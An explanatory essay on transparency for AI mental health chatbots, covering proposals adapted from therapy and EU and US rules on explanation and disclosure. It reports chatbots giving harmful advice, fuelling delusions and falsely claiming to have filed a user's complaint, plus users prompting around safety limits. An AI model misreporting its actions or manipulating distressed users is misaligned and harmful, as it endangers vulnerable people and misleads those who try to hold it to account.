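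Chatbots can easily seem authoritative. One participant in an interview study said of ChatGPT's advice, "it's pure science". Pendse and colleagues describe cases of psychosis, collected by Morrin and colleagues, in which people first used a chatbot for everyday tasks, came to trust it, and then asked it about personal matters. One woman stopped taking her medication after a chatbot told her that she "wasn't actually schizophrenic".

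Therapists usually begin by explaining their role, their approach, the limits of confidentiality and what clients can do if they are unhappy. Chatbot users seldom get such an introduction. In one of the interview studies, all the participants had first used chatbots for something other than mental health support, several of them for programming.

Pendse and colleagues call their alternative "reflective interpretability", which is much broader than interpretability in the usual sense. They think users should be able to make sense of how a chatbot produced its outputs, and should know the fixed limits of its support and what triggers them. The interface should also encourage users to reflect on outputs and interpret them in ways that serve their long-term wellbeing. Pendse and colleagues avoid the word "explainability" because they think explanations treat people as passive recipients of an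 authority's knowledge. They base their approach on informed consent in mental health care, which they describe as a continuing conversation between client and clinician.

### Four proposals borrowed from mental health care

They propose four designs, each adapted from an existing practice. In the one adapted from psychotherapy, the chatbot would explain its role when a conversation turns to mental health. It would say what support it can and cannot offer, what kinds of data it learned from and how it produces replies. It would then ask what the person wants from it and keep the answers as standing instructions.

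One proposal is to adapt the advance directive from crisis care, a document in which people say how they want others to treat them in a crisis. Users who opted in would describe the signs that they are in trouble, what helps and whom they trust. The cook might have written that he complains about work most nights and that the clinic should phone his sister before sending anyone. Those instructions would probably have affected what happened to him that evening more than any explanation of the model.

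Psychiatrists often adjust a drug's dose in steps, using the patient's feedback to balance benefits against side effects. Pendse and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could adjust its support in the same way, by regularly asking what is helping and showing how the conversation might go under a different kind of therapy. Many users now find out what helps by trying one prompt after another. A clinic could apply the same idea to emergencies, starting with a message, then phoning, and sending a team only if neither resolves the emergency.

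The last proposal is a route for complaints, modelled on appeals against refusals to pay for care. A dedicated team would investigate harmful conversations and tell users why the chatbot behaved as it did. Pendse and colleagues describe a man who felt that ChatGPT had misled him into delusions of saving the world. When he tried to report this, ChatGPT gave him the false impression that it had filed a report, and OpenAI's support staff sent boilerplate replies. Of the four proposals, this one depends most on understanding the model, because investigators would have to explain why it wrote what it did, which may be difficult.

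Pendse and colleagues argue for their design proposals but did not run a trial of any of them. They recommend measuring whether such features increase people's sense of agency without making them less willing to seek support. Extra steps could put people off, since many users value how easily they can start a conversation.

The research on distress also gives the introduction less direct support than it may seem to. If distressed people find new information hard to process, a message about training data may do little for someone already in crisis. This is a good reason to explain the tool beforehand and again afterwards, but many people in the interview studies turned to chatbots during intense distress, so there may be no calm moment at the start. The introduction also depends on the chatbot noticing that the subject has changed, which it will sometimes fail to do.

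If distressed users treat outputs as instructions, developers have good reason to concentrate on making the outputs safer. But safety limits can also cause problems when users do not understand them. Some participants felt shocked and rejected when a chatbot cut off a conversation, especially if they could not tell why it allowed some topics and not others.

### What users say they want

In the interview studies that Pendse and colleagues cite, participants had little understanding of how chatbots produced their replies. Some suspected that companies would misuse what they wrote, and left out identifying details. Others wanted a particular kind of therapy or an adviser who understood their culture, and one person outside the United States felt as if they were talking to someone in California. Most of these complaints are about the service's rules, how it handles data and how well its advice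 fits the user, which developers could improve without making the model more interpretable.

*Advancing neurotech justice in youth digital mental health* (McFarland, Comeau and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-day workshop at Harvard with 17 experts and five students. The participants tried out prompts about young people's mental health, listed more than 20 possible principles for AI mental health tools and ranked them in an anonymous survey. They kept five: transparency, accuracy, privacy, fair access and a focus on users' needs. For transparency, they wanted developers to disclose when a user is talking to AI and to give information that users can understand and act on, instead of only technical details. Five students are too few to represent young people in general, and McFarland and colleagues acknowledge that the list resembles those experts have drawn up elsewhere.

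The cook's situation is different because a clinic's tool flagged him when he had not asked for an assessment. A service could learn what patients in his position want by interviewing people after crisis visits about what staff told them and what they would have liked to know.

### When explaining does harm

More explanation can make people trust a tool too much. Pendse and colleagues warn that extra information might make an output look more valid and users less careful. In Jacobs and colleagues' experiment, wrong advice still misled clinicians when it came with reasons. A distressed patient with no medical training may be even easier to mislead, particularly if the reasons are unfaithful.

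Reading a model's reasoning could also be upsetting. Pendse and colleagues imagine a user reading "my next step is to persuade the user to shift their beliefs" and feeling manipulated. Therapists also keep some of their thoughts about clients to themselves. Pendse and colleagues would give users enough well-timed information to preserve their agency without showing them everything. However, a model's reasoning sometimes mentions influences that its final answer omits, so an independent reviewer should still be able to read the reasoning when a patient complains.

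A result may also change how patients see themselves. If a nurse tells the cook that he is "high risk", he may start to treat every bad evening as a warning sign, even though the flag was a mistake. The finding that distressed people take neutral information personally makes this plausible, but it is not direct evidence about risk scores. Wording such as "The software picked out your message and we wanted to check on you" might help, because it describes what happened without giving him a label.

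The most difficult objection is that people could learn from explanations how to hide their risk. Someone who knows which phrases bring a crisis team can avoid using those phrases. In two of the interview studies, users designed prompts to get past a chatbot's safety mechanisms. Pendse and colleagues also cite a news report about a teenager who got past such mechanisms, obtained information about suicide and later took his own life. They propose telling users what triggers a chatbot's limits, which could make those limits easier to get past.

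But people have found ways around these limits without anyone explaining them, so secrecy offers only partial protection. Secrecy may also lead patients who don't know what follows a flag to fear the worst and mention nothing. A reasonable compromise is to tell everyone what can happen after a flag but not to publish the phrases or cut-offs that produce one. The clinic would still have to tell the cook about the overdose entry, because otherwise he could not correct it.

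### European rights to an explanation

If the cook lived in the European Union, his most useful right would be to see the data an organisation holds about him and have errors corrected. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people this right whether or not software made a decision, and it has little to do with explaining models. He could use it to find the mistaken record of an overdose and have it removed.

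The GDPR gives further rights when a decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The organisation must then provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received suggested that her credit was good.

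The CJEU held that the applicant had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she had to be able to understand the reasons for the decision in order to contest it. The complexity of the process did not remove the duty to explain it. The ruling did not concern language models, but the words "actually applied" seem to rule out explanations that do not reflect how a decision was made.

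The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. The cook, for example, could be told that his score would have been 41 without the overdose. The clinic should get that number by rerunning the tool, because language models' own accounts of what would have changed their answers are unreliable. According to the CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

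The cook might not be able to use this ruling, because a nurse decided to call the crisis team. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a commentary by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes an earlier case, SCHUFA, in which the CJEU decided that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. If the nurse called the team for every flag without reading the messages, the cook could argue that the same principle applies. His argument would be much weaker if she had read the conversation and formed her own view. The GDPR also restricts the use of health data in fully automated decisions about health, generally requiring safeguards and either explicit consent or a substantial public interest.

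The EU's AI Act avoids this difficulty because its right to an explanation also covers decisions that people make using a tool's output. *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, lets a person ask the organisation using the tool to explain the main elements of the decision and the tool's role in reaching it. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. An explanation to the cook would have to cover the nurse's decision as well as the score.

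However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act. Many medical devices count as high-risk under Annex I instead, and the right does not apply to them on that basis alone. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give an example close to the cook's case, a chatbot that judges the urgency of messages to an emergency mental health service. The draft treats it as an Annex III system if it performs no clinical assessment or diagnosis.

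If the chatbot also assessed patients clinically, it might be a medical device, and its classification would be less clear. One paragraph of the EU draft guidelines can be read as putting such triage tools under Annex I instead of Annex III. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) concludes that both can apply at once. If only Annex I applied, a patient would lose the right to an explanation under Article 86 because the tool did more clinical work, which is hard to justify. The guidelines are not binding and may change. A commentary by AlgoSoc also warns that operators may use the Act's exceptions to argue that a system is not high-risk, which would remove the duty to explain it.

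Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, the date given in the Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), an Austrian consumer manual. In July 2026, the European Union adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules for classifying high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. It did not postpone Article 86, but the right depends on that classification, so patients probably cannot rely on it in practice until December 2027. Tools already on the market by then may be exempt from the Act's high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

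The duty to tell patients that they are talking to a machine takes effect sooner. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) lists this duty to inform users among the transparency rules in Article 50, and the Omnibus kept its original date of August 2026. It would cover the cook's chatbot, but not a separate program that only read his records.

### Disclosure and consent in American states

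American states have concentrated on disclosure, consent and limits on what AI may do in therapy. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which became law in August 2025, covers therapists who record or transcribe sessions and use AI to help with tasks such as keeping notes. They must tell the client in writing that they will use AI, state the specific purpose, and get written consent. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent, and the client can withdraw consent later.

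The Act also forbids licensed therapists from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or "detect emotions or mental states". They must review and approve any AI-written treatment plan before using it. A violation can bring a penalty of up to $10,000. If the cook's clinic were in Illinois and a licensed therapist ran the service, the chatbot and probably the risk tool would be unlawful, however well the clinic explained them. The Act does not give clients a right to the reasons for an output. Its definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so the consent rule does not clearly cover psychiatrists.

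*5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) reports that five more states, including Colorado and Maine, have joined Illinois and Nevada in restricting AI therapy. Other states have narrower rules. According to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*, Tennessee and Idaho prohibit chatbots from presenting themselves as qualified mental health professionals, while Utah allows mental health chatbots that make the proper disclosures. The American Medical Association's *Issue brief state legislative update AI health care* reports that Texas and Utah have passed laws on AI in clinical care more generally.

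About a dozen states have laws on companion chatbots, which people use for company and often for emotional support. Some of these laws require regular reminders that the user is talking to AI, and certain states require them every three hours for adults and every hour for minors, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). A reminder meets a patient's claim to know about the tool, but it does not help them contest what the tool did. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) found that many states had introduced bills on liability for harm caused by AI tools, but none had passed so far that year. A patient seeking compensation would therefore usually have to rely on older laws, such as those on malpractice.
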